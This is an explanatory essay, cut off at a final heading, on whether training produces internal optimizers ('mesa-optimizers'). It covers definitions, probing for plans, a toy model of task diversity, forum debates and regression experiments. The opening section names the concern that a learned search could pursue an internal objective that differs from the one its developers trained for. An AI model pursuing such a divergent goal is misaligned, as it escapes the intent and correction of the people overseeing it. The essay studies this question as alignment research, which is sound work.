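# Why predicting humans, deeper networks and varied training might produce internal optimizers

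## What counts as an optimizer inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, by trial and correction on examples. The trained network then turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label, a board position into a move, or a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. Some networks might do this by running a search of their own, generating possible outputs or plans and picking those that score well by a criterion inside the network. AI safety researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or internal optimizer. They worry about this possibility because developers write the criterion used in training but not the one the network's own search would use, and the two could differ.

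### Training, layers and forward passes

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how bad those outputs are. Calculus then gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the loss. The procedure changes every weight slightly in that direction and repeats with the next batch. Nobody specifies what the network should compute between input and output, and gradient descent keeps whatever computations lower the loss.

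The network is a stack of layers, each working on the numbers, or activations, that the layer below produced. Current language models use a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes each transformer layer as adding its results to a shared running state. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a small sub-network then transforms the information at each position separately. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The number of layers, or depth, limits how many consecutive steps fit into one pass. A language model makes a forward pass to produce each token (a word or part of a word), then appends the token to the text before making the next pass.

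Language models learn first by next-token prediction. After "The Eiffel Tower stands in", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is small if the token that really came next had a high one. For a text of $n$ tokens, the formula in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) comes to

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

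the average surprise at each token, given everything before it.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, by moving a piece in a game or writing out a whole solution, and receives a score rather than a correct answer for each token. In the experiments of *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), for instance, a language model generates a full sequence and gets a single reward for it, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward. Unlike a predictor, which has to match text that somebody else wrote, a reinforcement learner can do anything that scores well. The type of training does not settle which algorithm the weights carry out, even though reinforcement learning sounds much closer to goal-seeking than prediction does. A predictor might still need a search to predict well, and a game player might score well on habits alone.

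### An optimizer by its structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the definition that later writers have argued over. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. If the trained network also fits it, there are two optimizers. The training process is the *base optimizer*, and the network is the *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above). The criterion used in the network's own search is the *mesa-objective*, or internal objective.

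A toy example shows how the internal objective can differ from the training objective. Suppose an agent is trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. The agent's behavior shows which of the two it learned only when it is put in a maze where they differ, such as one with blue doors and red furniture.

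A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't compare ways of doing so. Its designer did that search earlier, when considering possible tools for the job. According to Hubinger and colleagues, image classifiers are generally like the cap, because training optimized them for low error but they run no optimization themselves. Even a system that isn't an optimizer has what they call a behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. For a bottle cap, this may be no more than "behave like a bottle cap".

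On some tasks, training creates no pressure to search. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a short list of rules (complete your own line, block your opponent's, make or prevent a double threat, and so on) is enough for perfect play, so a network that has learned them would not play better by searching through future moves.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger argued for defining optimizers by what happens inside a network, even though behaviour is much easier to observe, because behaviour in training cannot distinguish a network with an internal objective from one with a large collection of good heuristics. The two may produce identical outputs on every training example and then behave very differently in new situations. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to forecast. Hubinger agreed that it selects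 mostly on behaviour, but said that when several networks behave equally well, the biases of the training process, for example towards simpler functions, determine which one training produces. Reasoning about those biases requires knowing what each candidate looks like inside. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, consisted mostly of heuristics. It clearly behaved as if trying to win, but perhaps had no coherent internal objective.

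### Heuristics and amortized optimization

In this debate, a heuristic is a rule, fixed during training, that maps a situation to an output without comparing candidates, such as "castle early" in chess. Heuristics need not be crude. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge draws a distinction that explains how a system can appear to search without doing so.

Direct optimization computes an answer for the case at hand. Given a situation $x$ and a score $U$, it looks for

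$$y^* = \arg\max_y U(x, y)$$

on the spot, and starts afresh with the next situation. Amortized optimization takes a collection of situations with good answers, $(x_i, y_i)$, and fits a function to them:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the function's weights and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. When a new situation arrives, the system just outputs $f_{\theta^*}(x)$. Collecting the answers and fitting the function is expensive, but this happens once, and every later use is cheap. The cost spreads over many uses, as with a loan, which is where the word "amortized" comes from.

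In chess, a program that searches a tree of moves and replies needs only the rules and a lot of computing time. An amortized player would have to train on millions of games, but could then choose moves quickly, without searching. With more time, the tree search can look further ahead, including into positions unlike any before, while the amortized player plays well only where its fitted function generalizes. Many strong systems combine both methods. The Go program AlphaGo used learned judgements to suggest promising moves to its search and to shorten the evaluation of positions.

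Millidge points out that nearly all of today's machine learning is amortized optimization in this sense. The question then becomes whether a function trained to fit good answers sometimes ends up with a direct optimizer inside it, because solving each problem afresh is the best way to get the answers right.

### Selection, control and four test cases

Abram Demski thought the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues captured only half of what people mean by optimization. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) uses *selection* for processes that can try any candidate, get feedback on each, and are judged only on the final choice. A heat-seeking missile is an example of *control*. It steers with sensors and fins through a single flight, each adjustment changes which adjustments remain possible, and the full result is known only when it is too late to change it. Hubinger and colleagues' definition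 includes selection but not control. Demski admits that the distinction is informal, and difficult cases are easy to find. A chess program, for example, has to play each game well move by move, which is control, and it does so by selecting among simulated moves.

An ordinary thermostat fails the 2019 test because it doesn't choose among candidate actions. It has an explicit target temperature, but it only compares the current reading with that target and switches the heating accordingly. Demski's missile is a harder case because it may also have a simple model of where its target is heading, and compute its course from that model by formula. It then has an explicit objective and a model of part of the world, but it still doesn't count as an optimizer because it never compares possible courses.

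A lookup table, which stores a separate output for every input, is also not an optimizer, and is an even clearer case. Hubinger and colleagues write that such a model "will never be a mesa-optimizer". This holds however good the entries are, because the definition concerns structure, not performance. An impossibly large table with the best move for every chess position would play exactly like a perfect engine without doing any search.

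A conventional chess engine is clearly an optimizer, because it generates moves, scores the positions they lead to, and picks a move by its score. It is not an *internal* optimizer in the sense used here, because programmers wrote its search by hand. The open question is whether training can produce an optimizer that nobody wrote.

If evolution is treated as the training process, people may be an example of an optimizer produced by optimization. On AXRP, Filan suggested to Hubinger that people live much of their lives on autopilot, on instinct, or on plans made long ago. Hubinger replied that people clearly search and plan at least some of the time, which is enough to count as optimizers, though it makes them a "relatively non-central" example. Millidge reads the cognitive science similarly, as showing that people act from habit in familiar tasks or under mental load, and plan deliberately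 when a task is new and they have the energy.

### Where the definition comes under strain

One difficulty is that people do not seem to have a single objective. Somebody may train for years as a musician and then give it up for medicine, with no fixed score in their head that both choices maximized. Capable networks could turn out the same way, with broad skills that do not divide neatly into a search and an objective. Such a system might have no internal objective and still be dangerous. Hubinger conceded on the podcast that the concept does not cover every model worth worrying about. The 2019 paper makes a similar point in a footnote, which assumes that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective but grants that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

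A network that contains a search is not necessarily an optimizer itself. For example, a language model might predict the next move in the record of a chess game by using one part of the network to search for strong moves for White and the rest to adjust the result to the player's rating, and it could end up predicting a blunder. The search's criterion is a win for White, or a win for Black one move later, but it would be odd to conclude that the network wants White to win. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a network that implements an optimization process, not a subagent that has emerged within it. This clarifies the term but leaves the chess predictor as a borderline case. Such cases matter because one of the main arguments for internal optimizers applies to predictors of human behaviour.

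People can misjudge a program's objective even when its code is readable. Filan described a program that finds the shortest path through a maze, although the names in its code suggest that it looks for the longest. A variable with "utility" in its name holds the path's length, and a function with "maximizer" in its name minimizes. Hubinger concluded that the objective is whatever the computation selects for. That seems right, but a trained network doesn't have even misleading labels, so someone has to find out by experiment what it computes.

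### Testing for a plan

A more practical criterion comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with. For Bush and colleagues a plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

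1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

This definition is looser than the 2019 one in that it doesn't require locating an explicit objective function, and an agent that drafts a single plan and repairs it would seem to qualify. It is also stricter in one way, because a search whose result the rest of the network ignores would fail the third condition.

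To check the conditions, Bush and colleagues first looked for plans using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information off a network's activations. A probe might predict whether the agent will later push a box off a particular square, and in which direction. Their probes were linear, meaning that for each possible answer $k$ the probe learns a vector $w_k$, computes the product $w_k \cdot g$ with the activations $g$, and chooses the answer with the highest value. Together, the answers for the whole board look like a route. The researchers then checked whether such routes grew and changed while the agent was computing, and whether better routes replaced bad ones.

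A probe that works well shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the method's correlational nature among the standing criticisms, and Barez and colleagues describe three ways a probe can mislead. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property. Later layers may never use the information, which could be left over from earlier processing. And a powerful enough probe can work out the answer by itself. This last problem is especially serious when probing for plans, since anyone who can see a Sokoban board can guess a good deal about where the boxes will go. Researchers therefore run controls, such as training the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy remains. Bush and colleagues trained probes on both the raw board and the agent's activations and compared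 the results.

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and watch what the network does. They can delete what a probe found by removing the component of the activations $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

or they can copy that component over from a run on a different input. Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector to the activations at chosen squares, so as to write a different route into the agent, and checked whether it then took that route (mostly it did, and far more often than with random vectors of similar size). If the decoded plan were a by-product that nothing downstream reads, rewriting it should make no such difference.

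Interventions also have limits, since a deletion may leave traces behind or damage something else. Unchanged behaviour proves little, because the network may have another way to produce the same result. Steering an agent with a plan does not establish the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. Establishing that requires observing the agent drop a plan because of what the plan would lead to.

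### Three arguments and four claims

Hubinger and colleagues gave early versions of three arguments that training might produce internal optimizers. The first is that environments too varied for fixed rules should favour a network that works out what to do in each new situation. The second is that a network trained on data that people produce, or appear in, does better if it models people, and since people plan and choose, the network might also use that machinery for its own planning and choosing. The third is that greater capacity (a wider range of functions and algorithms that a network can represent) and greater depth make room for a search that a smaller or shallower network could not run.

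The evidence on these arguments bears on four different claims, and support for one can easily be mistaken for support for another. A network *models agents* if it represents their beliefs, goals or reasoning in order to predict what they will do. It *models the world* if it holds a representation that predicts the results of actions, as Demski's missile does for its target without searching. It *searches* if, while running, it generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses based on the results, as a route finder does for any destination a driver enters. It *has a goal of its own* if an internal criterion keeps guiding its choices across situations, rather than being taken temporarily from an instruction or from the person whose next move it is predicting.

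## The argument that varied environments favour internal search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied environments favour search. They based this argument on whether optimization happens during training or afterwards, and illustrated it with a small mathematical model.

They measure optimization in bits. One bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half, so selecting one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits (a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation). The argument has four premises:

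1. Reliably good performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, because something has to rule out the policies that perform badly.
2. This work can happen in training, when gradient descent selects a well-tuned network, or at run time, when the network selects well-tuned actions.
3. Training has to spread its work over all the tasks, since the heuristics it builds must hold whichever task comes up.
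4. A search at run time puts all its work into the task at hand, even if that task never came up in training.

If all this is right, a network gains more from searching for itself as its tasks become more numerous and more different.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that heuristics were usually a better choice than search, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Their exceptions were Go, chess and shogi, which branch so quickly that most positions are new. The best programs for these games used a hand-written tree search. The researchers suspected that an ordinary reinforcement learner would have to learn something like a tree search internally to play chess well.

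### A toy model

Suppose that an environment consists of $N$ tasks, and that each requires a completely different policy. The model has three other quantities:

- $P$ is the total optimization, in bits, that training applies. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimization, in bits, that the network performs at run time on whichever task it faces.
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training must spend to get a network capable of $x$ bits of search.

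The rest of the training budget, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning heuristics, and each task gets an equal share of it. Each task also gets the full $x$ bits of search. If training settles on the $x$ that gives each task the most optimization in total, then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{f'(x)}{N} + 1 = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad f'(x) = N.$$

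Adding one more bit of search takes $f'(x)$ bits of training, which would otherwise have added $f'(x)/N$ bits of heuristics to every task. If each extra bit of search takes more training than the last, adding search is worthwhile until $f'(x)/N$ reaches one. With more tasks, $f'(x)$ can rise higher before that happens.

Suppose the budget is $P = 10{,}000$ bits and an amount $x$ of search uses $f(x) = 10x^2$ of them. Then $f'(x) = 20x$, and the best amount of search is $x = N/20$, as long as the budget allows it.

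| Tasks ($N$) | Best $x$ | Cost of building the search | Heuristics per task | Total per task | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 4,000 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 1,000 | about 31.6 | 10,000 | 0 | about 31.6 | 10 |

With 1,000 tasks the formula gives 50 bits of search, but these would take 25,000 bits of training. The training budget allows only $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6, bits of search, which leaves nothing for heuristics. From about 632 tasks upwards, this limit holds the total at 31.6 bits, while the total for a network without search falls towards zero as tasks are added.

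At 100 tasks the best network already contains a search, but the search improves the total by only 2.5 per cent. So a network might contain a search that hardly matters to its performance.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the shape of $f$. Hubinger and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If the first 2,000 bits bring no improvement, search has no net benefit until there are about 283 tasks. Even then, gradient descent might never reach the search algorithm, because it moves by small improvements and those first bits would provide none. They also note that $x$ has a ceiling, since a network has limited computation available when it runs.

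### Objections to the premises

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of the paper, under the title *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Readers questioned most of the premises, and the authors replied to some of the objections.

One reader found bits of optimization a confusing unit and asked how many times gradient descent halves the space of possible networks. Another suggested working backwards from the result. If one in $2^{20}$ settings of the weights has a loss as low as the trained network's, then training has applied 20 bits of optimization. On this reading the first premise is close to true by definition. If good policies are rare, something has to select one, and the dispute is about what that something is.

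The most sharply criticized assumption, given in a footnote, is that $f(x)$ in the toy model doesn't depend on the environment, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. A commenter called this "blatantly false" for anything except an idealized optimizer with unlimited computation. A practical search needs knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if all the links run one way and never form a loop. A search that exploits this fact is a different program from one that can't. An author replied that $f(x)$ "definitely will vary with the environment", but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and much less in how hard it is to build an optimizer. The commenter "quite strongly" had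 the opposite intuition. The footnote now describes $f(x)$ only as "relatively independent" of the environment.

More variety doesn't lead to more search if the optimization needed to produce a given amount of search grows in proportion to the number of tasks, $N$. Suppose that $f(x) = 10x^2 \cdot N/100$, where $x$ is the amount of search in bits. The condition for the best $x$ becomes $20x \cdot N/100 = N$. The $N$ cancels, so the best amount of search is 5 bits whether there are 100 tasks or 4,000.

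Another commenter doubted that search generalizes as well as the fourth premise implies. Search does so only if the system can accurately judge what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, had the exact rules of each game, so its search could simulate moves perfectly. The developers of the strongest Dota 2 and StarCraft players had no such simulator and relied on training instead. In the toy model, suppose that only a quarter of the search's bits improve the outcome, because its predictions are often wrong. With 400 tasks, the best $x$ drops from 20 to 5, and the total is 25.6, barely above the 25 that heuristics achieve alone. Variety may well make this problem worse, since the learned predictions and values that a search depends on can also fail in the new situations where fixed rules fail.

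The same commenter expected that a large enough bundle of heuristics could play chess well without any search. One of the authors believed that AlphaZero's network played at about the level of an International Master without its tree search, and suspected that the network still did some searching internally. The author saw the difference as one of degree, with heuristics doing fairly well in a varied environment and added optimization doing better. The commenter thought heuristics could reach any level of performance. Another participant offered a counterexample in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the whole string after each turn. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the result is a 1. Hash functions are designed to have no exploitable pattern, so it is hard to see what heuristic could work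 here, but a tree search solves the game easily. The commenter conceded the case and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted that they had not yet defined the term.

So the disagreement is largely about how much exploitable structure realistic tasks have. The toy model assumes that no two tasks share any part of a good policy, which is an extreme case. A forum reader pointed to pre-training as evidence against this assumption. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with the same prediction policy. If 400 tasks fall into 20 families, and one set of heuristics serves each family, training splits its budget 20 ways instead of 400. The best amount of search is then a single bit, which raises the total from 500 to 500.5. Hubinger and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that $N$ is "somewhat vague", because the same environment can count as many instances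 or a few, depending on how finely it is divided.

Experiments have since found that training on one task can help a model learn another. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) compared training on one skill with training on a mixture of skills, using the same total amount of training. In some cases, including three-digit addition and a collection of written language tasks, models learned the skill faster from the mixture. Mixtures don't always help. For example, practice on mathematics problems in Spanish is unlikely to help a model write English poems.

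Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a more extreme case. Their networks had to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits of a string was odd or even. Four simple tasks each used a different set of four bits, and a composite task used all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. With the simple tasks mixed in, 27 out of 40 learned it, although the composite task made up only a fifth of the data. Perhaps the early layers learned to solve the simple tasks and later layers combined the answers. The toy model implies that mixing in the simple tasks should make the composite task harder to learn, because splitting training five ways leaves less for each task. Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived", and it isn't clear that effects this strong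 occur in ordinary training.

What the tasks share could itself be a search, so none of this is evidence against search as such. The toy model relies on this possibility, assuming that one search can serve every task without extra tailoring while each heuristic can serve only one. In practice, heuristics carry over to some extent and searches need some tailoring, and both facts weaken the pressure towards search.

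### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from what tasks have in common. When a task requires very complicated behaviour, training's bias towards simplicity should favour a compact way of producing it, such as a search. The network then stores only a method for finding out what to do, instead of storing what to do in every case.

The example given for this argument is a network that must output the path from the start of a single maze to its exit, which involves 10,000 choices between left and right. Writing down the choices takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze takes only a few lines, however long the maze is. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might find the general solver even if it only ever used one maze. Variety is therefore not strictly necessary on this argument, though the effect should be greatest where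 details vary widely and the same high-level strategy always works, as in chess. A network trained to classify random noise would gain nothing, because noise has no shorter description.

In 2021, Hubinger said on AXRP that search both generalizes well and is a relatively simple procedure. For that simplicity to matter, training must favour programs with short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh the time they take to run. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect some bias towards simplicity. Developers often add explicit penalties on the weights, limited network size favours compact programs, and experiments have found that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to compute quickly would favour heuristics.

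Ivan Vendrov (2022) disputed this assumption in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. The length of the shortest program that does a job, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, takes no account of running time. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order, which takes far too long for all but very short lists. People like short programs because a programmer's time costs more than a computer's. Gradient descent adjusts a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov suggests at most 50 consecutive steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Gradient descent favours the network that gets the best approximate answers within those limits, and a search would use up computation and memory that better heuristics could have used. Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly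 generated mazes, where search takes relatively little computation and memory.

John Wentworth replied within days, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), that the critics had too crude a picture of search, in which a system generates complete plans one after another and discards the bad ones. A person planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks first for a gap in their calendar, because time is scarce, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. They solve an easier problem, with most of the constraints left out, and use the answer to help solve the full one. The same method works in a maze. Without the walls, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, so a solver can use straight-line distance to decide which corridors to try first. This way of producing heuristics is general and compact, so a network could search efficiently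 without storing separate heuristics for every goal. A search that accepts any goal can also call itself on parts of a problem, such as finding a route to a city halfway to the destination.

Vendrov moved a long way in response, and now thought it substantially more likely that such guided searches would emerge despite their cost. On the use of search within search, Vendrov objected that it helps only networks that can run the same layers repeatedly, which transformers do not do within a forward pass. (They can feed their own written reasoning back in, so this restriction matters less for today's language models.)

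Wentworth and Vendrov disagreed about whether training favours compact policies. Wentworth argued that a policy which needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that training favours small weights, which is not the same as a short description. If GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, were a compact program, developers should be able to shrink it by a factor of ten to a hundred, but performance dropped badly after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, didn't find this decisive, because having half of all directions in weight space free would already be a lot, and a free direction may involve many weights at once, so that no individual weight can be deleted. The compression argument is most convincing for tasks like random mazes, where the heuristics that compete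 with search are poor. For tasks with plenty of shortcuts, it depends on whether gradient descent favours compact policies, which neither side established.

### Evolution, plants and animals

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with evolution. They write that evolution could give plants only very simple policies, because it had to tune them for the world's huge range of circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can do some optimization of their own, using information about their immediate surroundings, and people can find good policies in circumstances that evolution never tested. They say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison "to live up to intense scrutiny", and present it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

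The comparison with evolution works best as an existence proof, because an optimization process with no foresight did produce creatures that plan. It is much weaker evidence that variety was the cause, since plants and animals live in the same varied world, yet only animals developed brains. In the toy model $N$ would be the same for both, so the difference would have to come from something else, such as how hard a search is to build or how useful it is to an organism that cannot move. It is also unclear which organisms count as optimizers. Demski's *Selection vs Control* treats plants as powerful control processes that the 2019 definition leaves out. A popular retelling, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, describes insects as following mechanical rules, although they have nervous systems.

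Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, gave a better explanation of why variety might have mattered. Living things often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response, and failing can kill them. This selects directly for general problem-solving, without any preference for compact programs. Ruthenis saw something similar in machine learning, where developers avoid repeating training examples.

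Evolution also differs from gradient descent in a way that made search more likely. It selects DNA, which produces the brain indirectly and therefore has to encode it compactly, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues point out this difference themselves, and Vendrov uses it to explain why people are a poor guide to what training will produce.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that evolution and AI training allocate resources differently. The essay argues against a prediction that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, as human capabilities did, but part of its reasoning applies here too. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Almost all of the learning therefore had to happen within lifetimes. AI developers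 instead put most of their computation into one long training run. They have experimented with two-level training, in which an outer process shapes an inner learner, but with a much smaller imbalance than evolution's. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computation for the inner learner than for the outer process, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation.

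Pope's comparison is with learning over a lifetime, and a network could still run a modest search without any such imbalance. The balance has also shifted since 2023, because language models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer and so do more of the work at run time. But we can't learn from evolution how much variety it takes for gradient descent to produce a search. People still dispute the analogy more widely, mostly over what it implies about the goals of AI systems. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is closer to breeding animals for chosen traits than to natural selection.

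### Keeping tasks narrow

If varied tasks encourage internal search, developers might avoid it by keeping each system's tasks narrow. Hubinger and colleagues suggested building many separate AI services, each trained on a restricted task, which together could do what a single general system does. They thought this approach might still be competitive with others.

Developers have mostly chosen broad training over narrow training. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most competent systems in any particular domain are now general ones, and that the best models for mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Even a model for a single domain is typically a general model with some extra training. Exceptions include self-driving cars, which don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues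 suggests that some narrow skills may be very hard to learn from narrow data alone. In reinforcement learning, some researchers deliberately create varied environments. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes a method that makes random changes to copies of an environment, discards copies that break the user's constraints and keeps the most diverse group.

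A possible compromise is to train a network broadly and then cut it down to the skill its users want. Michaud and colleagues tried this by removing the neurons that contributed least to one composite task, but the skills overlapped. Often, after they had removed as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining brought back part of an unwanted one. Extra training that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero separated the skills more cleanly. Even a clean separation might leave internal search in place, though. If broad training had produced a general search and the narrow task used it, the procedure would preserve it.

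Training from scratch on a narrow task doesn't guarantee against internal search either, if the compression argument is correct. Hubinger and colleagues' example of how a search might arise is a maze-solving network trained on only one maze, which is a very narrow task.

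## What networks learn as the number of training tasks grows

The toy model implies that search becomes more worthwhile as the number of tasks grows, but bits of search are hard to measure in a real network. It is simpler to measure how many training tasks it takes before a network stops relying on what it has stored about them and learns a method that also works on new tasks. Most experiments on this study in-context learning, where a network improves at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few words in a made-up code can work out how to encode the next one.

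### A controlled test with linear regression

The cleanest of these experiments comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression, the problem of finding a rule that multiplies each input number by some factor and adds up the results. A task is a hidden list of eight factors, $w$. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs $x_k$ and one output

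$$y_k = w \cdot x_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with a variance of 0.25. It has to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random before training began. Every training sequence then used one of those $M$ tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. Afterwards they tested the network both on the $M$ training tasks and on newly drawn ones.

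For both tests, a formula gives the best possible predictor. If the examples must come from one of the $M$ training tasks, the best estimate of $w$ is an average of those tasks, in which a task counts for more the better it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\right).$$

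This is the memorizing estimator ($\sigma^2$ is the noise variance). If the task could be any at all, the best estimate comes from ridge regression,

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs seen so far and $y$ the outputs. It fits the examples while pulling the factors slightly towards zero, and no training task appears in it.

The memorizing estimator and ridge regression differ sharply on a new task. For example, in a version with one input, the training tasks might have factors of 1 and 3, and the new task a factor of 5. After a first example of $x = 2$, $y = 10$, the memorizing estimator's estimate of the factor is almost exactly 3, and it can never exceed 3 however many examples follow. Ridge regression gives $20/4.25$, or about 4.7, and further examples bring it closer to 5.

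On the training tasks, however, the memorizing estimator is better than ridge regression for any finite $M$, because every training sequence comes from one of the $M$ tasks. Training therefore favors memorizing, and a network that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss than one that memorizes.

With up to about 64 tasks, the larger network that Raventós and colleagues trained (eight layers, with 128 numbers per position) closely followed the memorizing estimator. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did far better on new tasks than the memorizing estimator. To test whether this shift was only due to too little training, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of training sequences. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data pushed the network towards the memorizing estimator, as one would expect, but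 above it, the extra data made the network more like ridge regression. A shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain this, since even in the shorter runs the network saw about 3,900 sequences for each of 32,768 tasks.

A smaller network, with four layers and 64 numbers per position, had a threshold of about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks. In training runs of up to two million steps, it approached ridge regression early and then moved away if it had fewer tasks than the threshold, but kept approaching if it had more.

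Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks were still memorizing, only imprecisely. They replaced each task stored in the memorizing estimator with a spread of similar tasks, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. At moderate numbers of training tasks, the trained network still did better than this modified estimator. They also tested the networks on tasks halfway between two training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks failed on these in the same way as the memorizing estimator, while one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

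The threshold grew slowly as the problem got harder. It was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks with eight inputs, $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is good evidence for one part of the argument from variety, that a network can learn a general method from tasks that cover very little of what the method can handle.

### Larger networks memorize more

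Raventós and colleagues also found that adding layers to the smaller network, or widening it, raised its threshold, so it needed more tasks before it stopped memorizing. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold in the larger network, although performance got worse.

This complicates the argument that capacity favours internal optimizers. Extra capacity gives a network room for a general procedure, but also for storing the answers. In these experiments the room for storage mattered more, so the larger network needed more varied training to learn the general procedure. The larger network had about eight times as many weights as the smaller one, and its threshold was roughly eight times as high.

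But widening the larger network had no effect on its threshold, so the relationship isn't simply proportional. The researchers suspect that capacity matters only up to a point. General methods also need some capacity. For the version with 32 inputs, the researchers used a 12-layer network, which was large enough to match ridge regression.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also found that widening the sub-networks inside each transformer layer led to more memorization. They explain this with a formula that is directly relevant to Vendrov and Wentworth's dispute over whether training favors compact solutions.

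### Why the general method comes first and can fade

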